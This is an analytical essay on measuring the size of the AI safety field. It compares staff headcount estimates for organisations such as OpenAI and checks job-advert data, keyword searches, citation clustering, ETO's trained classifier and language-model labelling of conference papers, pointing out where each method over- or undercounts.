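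The 2022 version also made the uncertainty in its estimates clearer. It gave low, middle and high numbers for each organisation, with a note on the level of confidence. The range for the Leverhulme Centre was originally 5 to 70. The 2025 tables give one number per row and don't show which numbers came from complete staff lists and which were guesses.

### The growth rate

McAleese also estimated how fast the field was growing by adding up the FTEs of the organisations that existed in each year from 2010 to 2025 and fitting a curve to the yearly totals. For technical work, an exponential curve fitted best, with the number of organisations growing by 24% a year and the number of FTEs by 21%. At that rate, the number of FTEs doubles in a little over three and a half years.

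He had no staff numbers for earlier years, so he gave each organisation its 2025 number for every year since its founding. DeepMind, founded in 2010, therefore starts with 30 safety FTEs. Two older institutes have ten each, which brings the field's total for 2010 to 50 technical FTEs. The total passes 100 in 2016, when he adds OpenAI's 15 and several university groups at their 2025 sizes.

A reader who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing this kind of work, while McAleese's model gave about 50. McAleese agreed that his number was too high and suggested that a more realistic model would assume each organisation started with one person and grew steadily. He had used a similar method in 2022. This approach would give DeepMind about 11 safety FTEs in 2015.

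Overcounting people in the early years makes the curve flatter. The 2022 model, in which growth was gradual, gave 28% a year for technical researchers. The drop from 28% to 21% between the two posts doesn't show that growth slowed, because McAleese changed the model in between. One reader compared the 21% with a growth rate of 30 to 40% for research on making AI more capable and concluded that safety was growing more slowly. That may be true, but this curve can't establish it.

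McAleese's two totals give a growth rate without relying on the curve. Technical FTEs rose from about 300 in 2022 to about 600 in 2025, or 26% a year. But the totals cover different groups. The 2022 figure includes about 80 people from outside the listed organisations, and the 2025 list has no row for them. The 2025 list, however, includes organisations that existed in 2022 but that he had missed. Its rows for technical organisations founded by 2022 add up to about 400, a third more than he counted at the time, though some of those people have been hired since.

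Another reader argued that if every new version finds people who had been working on safety for years, the latest version must be missing people too. Going by past revisions, the true number of technical FTEs in 2025 would be 50 to 100% higher, or roughly 900 to 1,200. McAleese thought the pattern was a good observation and explained that he had both added organisations and changed the model. Only the added organisations support the reader's argument. Much of the revision for 2016, from fewer than 50 to more than 100, came from giving young organisations their present size, which is little evidence that the latest version is missing people.

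McAleese tested the old model against the new list. The model had predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, 22% fewer than the 620 he found. This is a weak test because he made both lists and looked harder the second time.

### Olson's count and the two numbers for OpenAI

In a March 2026 Bloomberg column, Parmy Olson gave what she called a rough estimate of the share of staff working on safety, covering only the leading companies. She wrote that investment in safety roles looked like a rounding error next to the money going into more powerful systems. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary on a news curation site, reports second-hand that about 373 of the more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%, work full time on safety.

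According to Mentat, the column doesn't define "safety" or explain how Olson counted. The summary also puts OpenAI's safety staff at roughly 200 and xAI's at two or three. The 3.4% figure is an average across the four companies, so it is a poor guide to any one of them.

If the 373 includes the 200 and the two or three, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have about 170 between them. McAleese estimated 70 technical FTEs at those two companies half a year earlier. So the later count is about two and a half times as high for them, and thirteen times as high for OpenAI. A broader rule applied evenly would be unlikely to produce such different ratios. Either the 200 covers more kinds of work than the other companies' numbers do, or McAleese's 15 for OpenAI was much too low even under his own rule, or both.

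A former employee's 2024 count helps check the figure of 15. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024, told Goldman that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence and that about 16 remained by August. He described people "individually giving up" rather than leaving as a group. The article names ten of the people who had left, including Leike and Sutskever.

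Kokotajlo had worked with these people and knew what they did each day, which an outsider can't learn from a website. But by the time he gave the second number, he had left OpenAI and become a critic of the company. OpenAI's spokesperson didn't offer a different count, but defended the company's safety record and its scientific approach to risk, and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial. Goldman noted that other people at OpenAI were working on the safety of its current models, and that some former members of the Superalignment team could continue similar projects in their new teams.

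| Figure for OpenAI | When | People | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, in Goldman | Before the 2024 departures | About 30 | Staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence |
| Kokotajlo, in Goldman | August 2024 | About 16 | The same |
| McAleese | September 2025 | 15 FTEs | Full-time technical safety and interpretability teams |
| McAleese, both tables | September 2025 | 25 FTEs | The above and governance staff |
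| Olson, as reported by Mentat | March 2026 | About 200 | Full-time safety staff, undefined |
| Zico Kolter, in court | 2026 | About 200 | Alignment, preparedness, guardrails, model behaviour, investigations |

The 16 and the 15 are close and use similar definitions of who counts, which makes McAleese's number believable for a small core of people working on future systems. But the match is limited evidence, because the two figures are a year apart and OpenAI was hiring quickly. The two figures of 200 also match, but they may both come from the company, in which case the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

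How OpenAI compares with other companies depends on whether its safety staff is counted as 15 or 200. In McAleese's table, it has the smallest technical safety staff of the three best-known companies, less than half the size of Anthropic's. By Mentat's figures, it has more safety staff than the other three companies combined. Replacing 200 with 15 would lower Olson's total to 188 and her share from 3.4% to 1.7%.

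Mentat adds that, three days after the column appeared, news outlets reported that OpenAI planned to nearly double its headcount during 2026. If the number of safety staff stayed at 200, their share of the total would fall by nearly half.

### "A few thousand"

80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* cites the figure of 1,100 but says it may be an undercount because it covers only organisations that call their work AI safety, the same reason the CHAI researcher gave. The article itself estimates that a few thousand people focus on the most important risks from artificial general intelligence. It gives no list or calculation, so the estimate is best read as the judgment of an organisation that has spent more than a decade advising people who want to enter the field.

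Counting the big companies more generously would not add thousands of people to McAleese's total. Olson's figure of 373 for those companies is fewer than 300 above McAleese's, and using it would bring McAleese's total to about 1,400. If thousands of people are missing, most of them would have to be in universities, in China, in government, or at firms that don't present themselves as safety organisations. That is possible, since McAleese's method is weakest in these places, but nobody has published a count of them.

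Figures from training programmes point in the same direction. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, has reached more than 7,000 people since 2021, and according to 80,000 Hours nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time AI safety roles. Many researchers entered the field before BlueDot existed or came by other routes, so its former students can't make up around nine in ten of the field, as they would if the total were only 1,100. Either the field had well over 1,100 people by 2026, or BlueDot counts as AI safety roles many jobs that McAleese would leave out. Growth since September 2025 explains some of the difference, but hardly most of it.

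Fellowships make it harder to decide who counts as working in AI safety. If the roughly 2,000 research fellows expected in 2026 train for three months on average, they will do about 500 FTEs of work that year. This is close to McAleese's whole technical total, so including them would nearly double the technical side of the field. He counts 20 for MATS and has no separate row for many smaller programmes.

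Counting support staff also changes the total. In an earlier estimate, 80,000 Hours put the number of people working directly on reducing existential risk from AI at about 400, with a 90% interval from 200 to 1,000. It estimated that about 800 more worked in complementary roles, a number it described as highly uncertain. Including them would have tripled the total.

80,000 Hours uses its figure to argue that the field is neglected, noting that the Nature Conservancy alone has 3,000 to 4,000 employees and the World Health Organization has more than 8,000. Those totals include accountants, fundraisers and receptionists, while the AI safety figure is meant to cover people whose work focuses on the risks. One of McAleese's readers made a more lopsided comparison, with the 690,900 FTEs in British "green jobs" in 2023. That statistic counts whole industries, so its AI equivalent would include every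 company that sells content filters or security software for AI systems. The field would still look small in a fairer comparison, but the gap would be narrower.

The guide to fieldbuilding reports that the number of people working full time on the risks of advanced AI rose 3,000%, from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025. That is more than 50% a year, compared with 21% for McAleese's curve for technical work. The guide takes its 2025 number, which also covers policy and advocacy, from McAleese, but its 2017 number comes from a count made at the time by Benjamin Todd, one of 80,000 Hours' founders. Much of the difference between the two growth rates therefore comes from the starting point. Todd's is probably better, because he didn't have to project a later staff list back onto 2017.

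### What job titles and job adverts show

Anyone can search a company's employees by title on LinkedIn, but this is an unreliable way to count safety staff. Many researchers and engineers at the leading AI companies have the title "member of technical staff", whether they work on interpretability or on making a model cheaper to run. A search for "safety" misses the safety researchers among them, and it also returns content moderators and building safety staff. People also update their profiles late or not at all. Profiles are more useful for checking a particular name, for example to see whether somebody on an old team page has left.

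Counters who read whole biographies do better, but they still have to judge each person. The compiler of one list of people in AI governance used websites and LinkedIn, made what they called a snap judgment on each, and counted some as half-time. That list gives 32 research FTEs to GovAI, a think tank on AI policy, 20 to Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and 12 to the Center on Long-Term Risk. McAleese's estimates for the same organisations are 40, 19 and 5, and both sets add up to 64. Two people using the same public pages can differ widely on single organisations and still agree on the total, which is a reason to trust the totals on such lists more than the figures for each organisation.

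Job adverts contain more detail than job titles because they describe the work. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) examined the open roles at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March 2026. Research made up 12% of the openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Sales and related work made up 31% at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI, up from 17% and 18% a year earlier.

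The two analysts warn against reading these percentages as a breakdown of current staff. A team with 20 openings could be large and growing, or it might not exist yet. One advert for a research engineer might lead to one hire, ten or none. A company building up a sales force will advertise mostly for salespeople even if most of its employees are engineers.

A safety team may post more job adverts when it is shrinking, because a stable team that nobody leaves has no posts to fill. In 2024, 14 of the 30 people on OpenAI's safety team left. If the company had wanted to replace them all, it would have posted 14 adverts, and a count of openings would have shown a surge in safety hiring in the year the team lost almost half its staff.

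Denain and Hutcheson have no separate category for safety. Alignment researchers presumably fall under research, and people who investigate misuse fall somewhere else. Their figures still give a rough upper limit on OpenAI's openings for safety research. The company's 21 openings for chip design were 3% of its total, so it had about 700 openings. About 50 of these, or 7%, were in research. Even if all 50 had been for safety research, which is very unlikely, they would have been a small part of the company's hiring that month.

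Counting safety openings requires reading job adverts and classifying them, so the total depends on the classification. 80,000 Hours runs a job board for people who want to work on problems such as the risks of AI. In one recent analysis, nearly half of the jobs it listed at AI companies called for information security skills. A count that excluded security work would omit those jobs.

Job adverts also show that companies differ in what work they do in-house, which affects the total staff count used to calculate the share working on safety. xAI had 27 openings for people who produce or label training data, while the other three companies had none for dedicated labellers and tend to buy such work from outside. If xAI employs its labellers directly, its total staff grows and its safety share falls relative to a rival that has the same safety team but contracts out its labelling.

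Job adverts are most useful as evidence that a kind of work exists. Denain and Hutcheson could tell from a few postings that OpenAI was developing a portable device with a camera. An advert for a biologist to test whether a model helps people make pathogens is likewise good evidence that a company runs such tests or plans to, but it doesn't show how large the team is.

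## Selecting safety papers by keyword, citation cluster and trained classifier

About 1.2 million AI articles came out between 2017 and 2022, according to ETO's *The state of global AI research*. At five minutes an abstract, one person would need about 50 years of full-time work to sort them. Counting safety papers across the whole of AI therefore requires a computer to do most of the sorting. The computer can search for keywords, follow the citations between papers, or apply a classifier trained on papers that people have already sorted.

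Precision and recall measure how well any of these methods works. Precision is the share of selected papers that are about safety under the chosen definition, and recall is the share of all safety papers that the method finds. Precision is fairly easy to check, since a researcher can read a sample of the selected papers. Recall is much harder to check because the missing papers are scattered among a million others, so researchers know more about the precision of most studies than about their recall.

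### Keywords

Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), at the University of Zagreb, made an early attempt to measure the field by keyword in *AI safety: state of the field through quantitative lens*. They wrote 13 queries on topics from explainability to reward hacking (when a system gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend) and ran them on Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for papers from 1985 to 2019. They adjusted the queries in Scopus until about 90% of sampled results were on topic. They left out some topics, such as verifiability, because no query gave clean enough results.

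A few of the queries, with examples of papers that each could miss, illustrate how much depends on the exact words:

| Topic | Words the record must contain | A relevant paper the query could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | "adversarial examples" | One that writes only of "adversarial attacks" |
| Distributional shift | "artificial intelligence", "distributional shift", and "generalization" or "safety" | One that says "machine learning" throughout |
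| Corrigibility | "AI", "risk", and "interruptibility" or "corrigibility" | One about off switches |
| Value alignment | "artificial", "ethics", and "value alignment" or "alignment problem" | A technical one that never mentions ethics |

Requiring an extra word such as "ethics" or "risk" removes many irrelevant papers, but it also removes relevant ones, and the study doesn't estimate how many. Juric and colleagues partly made up for this by searching every field of a record, except in the privacy query. In Scopus the fields include the reference list, so a paper can match because of the title of a work it cites.

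A precision of 90% means only that most of the papers fit the study's topics, which were broad. Common article keywords included "decision trees" (1,017 papers), "fuzzy systems" (929) and "genetic algorithms" (738). *Expert Systems with Applications* published more of the technical papers than any other journal. Much of this work is probably ordinary applied machine learning that produces an interpretable model, which is on topic if explainability counts as safety. Interruptibility and reward hacking, which are closer to the narrow definition, had far fewer papers. The study charts the growth of each topic but gives no total for the field.

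Keyword lists can also go out of date, and they take a lot of time to develop and maintain, as Aiken, Dunham and colleagues warn in *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (2024). The Zagreb list dates from January 2020 and contains none of the words "jailbreak", "red-teaming" or "scheming". Someone who reran it today would miss papers on those subjects unless the papers also used one of the older phrases, and could mistake a change of vocabulary for a fall in research.

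Someone counting papers can avoid some of this by searching for very common words and then reading the results. Balint Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh did so for *AI Safety for Everyone*. A paper had to contain a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word connected with a stage of a system's life, such as "design", "train", "operate" or "delete". They searched titles, abstracts and authors' keywords in Web of Science and Scopus in November 2023 and found 2,666 papers after removing duplicates. They added 117 more by following citations from 11 known papers, a method called snowballing.

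Reviewers then screened the 2,783 papers from the search, first by title and abstract and then by full text, and kept 383 (14%). A count based on the search alone would have been about seven times as high. "Robust" can describe any result that holds up, and "align" has several unrelated technical meanings, so most papers found with such words are probably not safety research.

The 2,666 papers are surprisingly few for such common words. A great many AI abstracts mention a robust model or system, so the two researchers probably applied a further limit that they don't describe. Another team running the same queries might start with many more papers.

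The rules for reading papers also affect the result. They excluded papers whose stated motivation didn't include a clear need for safe AI, and papers useful only in one particular application. A method for keeping a surgical robot within safe limits could fail the second rule even though safety is its whole purpose. Two almost identical papers on classifying noisy images could be treated differently under the first rule if one mentions safety in its introduction and the other discusses only accuracy. Noise and outliers were the most common source of risk in the 383 selected papers, so the selection is still broad even after this screening.

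### Citation clusters

Researchers tend to cite others who work on the same problem, even when they use different words for it. Citation clustering therefore groups papers by the citation links between them, so that someone counting papers can select whole groups. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, used clusters from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the research centre that ETO belongs to.

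They looked for research on robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a system learns what its goal should be, often from people, instead of having the goal written in. They began with keywords such as "adversarial example", "explainab*" and "human feedback", and listed the 42 clusters in which at least 5% of the papers contained a keyword and at least half were about AI. They read 20 to 30 titles from each cluster and removed those on subjects such as spelling correction and electronic health records, which left 13. They then read a random sample of titles and abstracts from each remaining cluster and kept the clusters in which at least 40% of the papers seemed relevant.

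| Area | Clusters kept | Papers | Relevant papers, from the sampled shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | About 5,600 |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | About 4,200 |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | 2,500 to 2,900 |
| Total | 8 | 15,197 | 12,400 to 12,700 |

The last column shows the size of each cluster multiplied by its estimated share of relevant papers. The figure for reward learning is a range because the brief gives two estimates of this share for each of two reward learning clusters. For one of them, the main text gives 81% and the appendix gives 56%. Each share is also uncertain by about ten percentage points.

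The low 5% threshold makes the method useful because it brings in relevant papers that a keyword search would have missed. A cluster can qualify when 95% of its papers contain none of the keywords, and all its papers are then counted. These include irrelevant papers, but sampling gives a rough estimate of how many.

Safety papers outside the selected clusters are harder to correct for. Toner and Acharya lost only about 530 relevant papers by rejecting five clusters at the last step. But the collection had nearly 2,000 AI clusters with over 1.9 million papers. If 1% of the papers in the other clusters were about safety, the selection would have missed about 19,000, more than the eight selected clusters contain. Toner and Acharya expected to miss some work this way, such as reward learning papers in a general reinforcement learning cluster.

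They also found a cluster of 1,268 papers on the future and risks of AI, which includes *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a well-known 2016 research agenda, and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. They described it in an appendix but left it out of the total because it didn't fit any of their three technical areas. So the total omits the cluster where researchers discuss AI safety by name, but it includes a cluster of 4,406 papers (29% of the total) almost entirely about adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a model fail. Silva and Oduro's narrow definition would put much of that cluster under reliability.

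Reward learning was the most doubtful area. Its largest cluster has 2,252 papers, mostly on robots that learn by copying a demonstration. Toner and Acharya called including such work a borderline decision, since much of it aims to make robots easier to teach and has little to do with misunderstood goals. Leaving that cluster out would lower the total to 12,945.

The count is hard to repeat later because new papers bring new citations, which change the clusters. CSET made a major update to its map before the brief appeared, and the eight clusters no longer existed in their original form, so Toner and Acharya could only give the closest match for each.

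### ETO's trained classifier

ETO took a different approach and trained a model to judge each paper separately. The model's job is to imitate people applying ETO's broad definition, under which safety research helps AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions" with few side effects. The definition comes with a list of topics that usually qualify and topics that usually don't:

| Usually included | Usually excluded |
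|---|---|
| Robustness to attacks, noise and unfamiliar data | General gains in accuracy or efficiency |
| Explainability | Most privacy-preserving machine learning |
| Alignment with human values and intentions | Arguments about which values are right |
| Unwanted bias in systems or their data | Use of AI against bias or crime elsewhere |
| Monitoring, control and testing in real use | Most public-policy research |
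| User training and other measures around a system | Research agendas and studies of the field |

The Zagreb study included privacy, policy and machine ethics, so the two broad definitions differ in important ways. As a rule, ETO's staff assumed that an article wasn't about safety if the case was unclear.

ETO's *Documentation* of its Merged Academic Corpus, the collection of over 280 million articles behind its figures, explains how ETO turned the definition into a model. Staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as safety or not. Other CSET researchers independently marked 256 of them and agreed with the first reader 75% of the time, a modest result given that marking at random with even odds would produce 50% agreement. The disagreement also limits how well any model can score, since a second reader would have agreed with some of its apparent mistakes.

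A few thousand examples are not many for training, so ETO used a technique called weak supervision, in which simple rules label articles in place of human readers. It added 15,000 unlabelled AI articles and split the combined set, using 15% to develop the rules, 15% for validation and 70% for training. It then wrote 83 rules, 69 based on words, text patterns or dates and 14 based on groups of articles with similar wording. A rule might label an article as safety research if its abstract contains a certain phrase, and otherwise give it no label.

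ETO kept only rules with a precision of at least 74% on the development set. Together, the rules covered 99% of the set's articles, with an average of about five votes per article, and contradicted each other on about a tenth of them. Software combined the votes into a probable label for every article in the training set. These labels are called "weak" because they come from fallible rules. ETO used them to train the final model with logistic regression, a standard statistical method that weights an article's features to estimate the probability that it is about safety.

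On the validation set, the model had a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8%. So about 27 of every 100 articles it labelled as safety were about something else, and it missed about 20 of every 100 real safety articles. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 76.3%. These results are respectable given how often the human readers disagreed.

ETO deliberately looked for likely safety articles for its validation set, including at conferences and workshops on the subject. Its published scores imply that about 31% of the validation articles were about safety, compared with roughly 2% of AI research as a whole. When safety articles are rarer, wrongly labelled ones make up a larger share of the articles labelled as safety, so precision across the full collection is probably well below 73%.

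The model can miss safety papers because it assesses only articles that a separate classifier has already identified as being about AI. Its results are fairly easy to check, though. ETO's *Documentation* of its add-on for OpenAlex, an open index of research, offers each paper's label as a free download, so a sceptic could read a few hundred papers labelled safety and estimate the precision independently.

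### From 2% to 56,000 articles

In April 2024, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reported about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, or 2% of AI research, though the rounded totals (30,000 of 1.2 million) give 2.5%. Toner and Acharya had suggested less than 1%, using an earlier version of the same collection. The two results don't conflict, because Toner and Acharya covered only three areas of safety research and an earlier period.

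Safety's share of AI papers differs widely between countries. Semafor, a news outlet that received ETO's findings first, reported that safety made up 5% of American AI papers from 2017 to 2021 and 1% of Chinese ones. Both the safety count and the AI total exclude Chinese-language papers, so the 1% is misleading only if Chinese researchers write in English more or less often for safety papers than for other AI papers.

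ETO's current data covers 2019 to 2024. ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with at least one author at an American organisation, and gives these as 21% of all safety articles. That implies about 56,000 safety articles worldwide, or between 55,000 and 58,000 allowing for rounding. China's 6,772 articles and 12% share imply almost the same total. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* counts more than 130,000 articles on large language models in the same years. It also counts nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine and puts them at roughly 10% of AI research, which implies about two million AI articles in total. Safety articles would then be nearly 3% of AI research.

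The American figures changed strangely between releases. In this table, the first two American totals and the last worldwide total are calculated from the others:

| Period | Safety articles worldwide | American share | American articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | About 30,000 | 40% | About 12,000 |
| 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | 30% | About 13,500 |
| 2019–2024 | About 56,000 | 21% | 11,829 |

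Each period shares five of its six years with the next. The number of American articles fell by more than 1,500 from the second period to the third. It should have risen, because the third period only replaces 2018 with 2024, and American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024.

The likely explanation is a change in the data. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* reports that the project dropped Web of Science as a source, losing about 7% of publications, and rebuilt its records of where authors work. ETO warned that some counts had fallen as a result. Faster growth in China and India could explain a lower American share, but not a fall in the number of American articles. The apparent halving of America's share across the three releases is therefore probably due partly to ETO's data changes.

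### Why Bosch makes the top ten and OpenAI doesn't

ETO also ranks companies by the number of safety articles they published from 2019 to 2024. Google leads with 363, followed by Microsoft with 326 and IBM with 241. Robert Bosch, the German engineering company, is eighth with 93, and the Chinese technology company Baidu is tenth with 76, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear in the ranking.

A reader might blame the broad definition, which counts a car-parts maker's work on reliable sensors but leaves out research on dangerous AI. ETO's company profiles can be used to test this because they give the number of AI articles of every kind. ETO's *Bosch* and *OpenAI* provide the figures for those companies, and ETO has a similar profile of Anthropic.

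| Company | All AI articles | Safety articles |
|---|---|---|
| Bosch | 1,840 (2014–2024) | 93 (2019–2024) |
| OpenAI | 166 (2015–2025) | 20 (2015–2025) |
| Anthropic | 9 (2014–2024) | 9 at most |

Anthropic's low count has to come from the data source rather than the definition. The database lists only nine AI articles for Anthropic in total, so it would fall far below Baidu's 76 even if the definition counted all nine.

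OpenAI is absent from the top ten mainly because the database has few OpenAI papers of any kind. It would need nearly half of its 166 articles classed as safety to reach the top ten. Under ETO's definition 12% qualify, which is already several times the average for AI research, and a narrower definition would probably lower that share. OpenAI's output in the database also shrank by an average of 11% a year from 2020 to 2023.

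Bosch's rank is partly a result of ETO's broad definition of safety. At least 5% of Bosch's AI articles count as safety, a lower rate than OpenAI's, but Bosch has eleven times as many AI articles. Computer vision and robotics are among its main subjects, and ETO lists it among the most prolific corporate publishers on autonomy, the field that includes self-driving cars. Research on whether a car recognises a pedestrian in fog fits ETO's definition well. A narrow definition would exclude most such work and might well remove Bosch from the top ten, but it wouldn't bring Anthropic in.

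ETO's method of crediting papers probably undercounts the AI companies' work. ETO's *Documentation* of its company data explains that it links papers to companies through the authors' stated employers. If the employer is missing from the record, as it often is for preprints, no company gets credit. Such papers still count towards the overall total, according to ETO's *Documentation* of the Research Almanac. Some of Anthropic's preprints may therefore be among the 56,000 safety articles but not among the nine credited to Anthropic. Reports that a company publishes only on its website are less likely to be in the database at all.

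Ranking companies by citations would also change the order. OpenAI's 20 safety articles average 302 citations, or about 6,000 in total, while Bosch's 93 have about 5,500 in total. OpenAI's articles cover a longer period and have had more time to collect citations, so the comparison somewhat favors OpenAI.

### Bibliographies made by hand

Some researchers collect the papers themselves instead of trying to cover all of AI. In 2020 Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel published a bibliography on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. They included a work only if it was motivated by the problem of making such AI safe and had something substantial to contribute to that problem. One of their aims was to help donors judge the research output of safety organisations.

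Riedel and Deibel's test excludes most of what the automated methods find. A paper on noisy images passes ETO's test if it makes a system more reliable in use, whatever the researchers' motives, but it passes Riedel and Deibel's only if it was motivated by concern about transformative AI. This rule is hard to automate because researchers don't always state their motives in the abstract, and some leave out a concern about catastrophe when writing for a conference audience that might not share it. A person who knows the field can often tell anyway. The method's weakness is that compilers are most likely to find work by people and organisations they have heard of, so two compilers with different contacts would produce different lists.

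Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety, made a narrower collection for China, covering preprints and papers from April 2023 to May 2024 on the safety of frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models. It required a "substantial contribution" from Chinese authors, a stricter test than ETO's single author. From this collection, Concordia AI could report that researchers testing models were paying more attention to risks such as power-seeking and biological misuse, and that research on interpreting frontier models seemed limited. ETO's total can't show either finding, because it puts a study of a frontier model's internal workings in the same class as work on explainable credit scores.

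Curated lists are too small and selective to give the size of the whole field, but they could help measure a classifier's recall. Someone could look up each paper from a bibliography like Riedel and Deibel's in ETO's public labels and count how many the classifier had marked as safety. That would show how well a broad classifier finds papers in the narrow core of the field, which the overall recall of 79.8% doesn't measure separately.

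## Selecting safety papers with a language model

ETO's staff marked 2,806 articles by hand and wrote 83 rules to build their classifier. Using a large language model avoids most of that work, because the definition of safety can be written into a prompt. The model then reads each title and abstract and returns a label. Unlike a keyword search, it can use context to interpret ambiguous terms. Silva and Oduro point out that "alignment" can refer to human values or to lining up two images, and "bias" can be social or statistical.

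The AI Safety Research Tracker, a public dataset from 2026 supported by a grant from BlueDot, covers three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. It used DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese language model, to classify the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers that the conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026. The model classed 2,328 of the papers (4.2%) as AI safety.

### Four classes and their borders

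The model puts each paper in one of four classes: AI safety (frontier models and misalignment); truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. ETO's broader definition would also count much of the work on reliability, explainability and fairness as AI safety.

The language model then assigns each safety paper to one of 17 subdomains, such as interpretability or scalable oversight, and scores how central safety is to the paper on a seven-point scale. A paper devoted to catching a scheming model should score much higher than one that mentions safer answers as a side benefit of a new training method. Because the scoring happens after papers are classified as safety, each of these papers would still add one to the total of 2,328.

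Many papers fall near a border, and the prompt has to settle where they go. Silva and Oduro, whose four classes are almost the same as the tracker's, gave their model these rules:

| Borderline paper | Class |
|---|---|
| Social bias in a language model | Ethics, unless the paper treats it mainly as a frontier-safety problem |
| General insight into how models reason, even from a toy model | Safety |
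| Explanations for people affected by an AI decision | Ethics |
| Training methods that protect private data | Ethics |
| Attacks that extract training data from a large language model | Safety |
| Adversarial robustness of a narrow vision model | Reliability |
| Adversarial robustness of a language model or agent | Safety |

The rule on general insight has the largest effect. It includes a study of how a small network does addition, even if the researchers did the study only out of curiosity. Interpretability makes up 35% of Silva and Oduro's safety papers. Riedel and Deibel's bibliography would exclude such a study because it required papers to be concerned with transformative AI.

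*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) uses a prompt with a looser definition, in which safety research tries to ensure that advanced systems are "robust, reliable, and behave as intended". This definition covers the vision work that Silva and Oduro classify as reliability. The prompt includes a method that makes a language model less likely to produce harmful content but excludes protection against ordinary cyberattacks. It also excludes datasets and surveys that make no new contribution to safety or ethics, so a model that follows it strictly might drop some safety benchmarks.

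### From 9 papers to 999

| Conference year | Classed as safety | All accepted | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The tracker excludes NeurIPS 2026 because its creators finished before the conference took place. Safety's share is similar at all three conferences, so adding NeurIPS probably wouldn't change the 8.3% much. But if NeurIPS accepts about as many papers as in 2025, when Silva and Oduro counted 5,286, the same share would add around 440 safety papers to the count.

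The creators describe the growth in share as roughly 25-fold. That multiple uses 2019 as its baseline, when there were nine papers, and three more that year would have reduced it to 19. Measured from 2020, the share grew about 12-fold. The share grew substantially by any of these figures, but the multiple is hard to interpret without its starting year.

The count rose fastest between 2023 and 2024, from 101 to 370. ChatGPT was released in late 2022, and a paper often takes a year or more to go from idea to conference. Because the class centres on frontier models, it could include few papers before most researchers had such models to study, so some of the growth results from the definition.

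Silva and Oduro found nearly the same shares at their ten conferences: 1.5% in 2023, 4.0% in 2024 and 6.4% in 2025. This suggests another team can repeat the method and get similar results. The agreement is weaker evidence that the shares are accurate, because both teams used DeepSeek models and similar definitions, so they could have made the same mistakes.

The subdomains match less well than the totals:

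| Subdomain | Tracker (3 conferences, 2019–2026) | Silva and Oduro (10 conferences, 2020–2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training | 457 | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 127 |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 422 |
| Safeguards | 199 | 124 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 113 |
| Dangerous-capability tests | 55 | 11 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 14 |
| Control | 9 | 2 |

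Adversarial robustness and red-teaming both involve attacking models, and together they make up 25% of the safety papers in each dataset. The two models apparently differ mainly in how they divide this work between the two labels. Similarly, the tracker has five times as many papers on dangerous-capability tests as Silva and Oduro, but their separate subdomain for harm and trustworthiness evaluations, with 91 papers, may include some of the same work. A claim that a topic is neglected is therefore safer when it holds for a group of neighbouring subdomains. By that standard, the claim holds up fairly well for model organisms, biorisk and AI welfare, which each have five papers or fewer in both datasets.

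The datasets also differ on the early years. In the tracker, adversarial robustness was the largest subdomain from 2020 to 2022, while in Silva and Oduro's data more than half of the safety papers from 2020 were about understanding models. The tracker's model may have selected more papers on attacks against image classifiers. However, the datasets have only 26 and 34 safety papers from 2020, so relabeling a few could change the ranking of subdomains.

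### Checking the labels

The tracker's creators revised their prompt to make the labels fair by their own criteria. They publish the prompt and the model's reasoning for every paper, so readers can look up a doubtful label and report it. Their write-up doesn't report how often the model agrees with human readers, and the best evidence on its accuracy comes from similar studies.

Roytburg and Miller first searched for papers by keyword. Their keyword list found 91% of 75 known safety papers, but that figure overstates its coverage because the test papers came from the same surveys that had supplied the keywords. The list also had a false-positive rate of 41%, so they used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, to screen the 11,831 papers that contained a keyword. It kept 6,442 on safety or ethics.

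Two people checked 120 of Gemini's decisions. One agreed with the model on 109 and the other on 113, and they agreed with each other on 111. Roytburg and Miller report a Cohen's kappa of 0.925 between the two people, but 111 divided by 120 is exactly 0.925, so the figure is almost certainly the plain rate of agreement. Kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance, so the true kappa would be lower. Still, the model agreed with each person about as often as they agreed with each other, which is close to the best a classifier can do.

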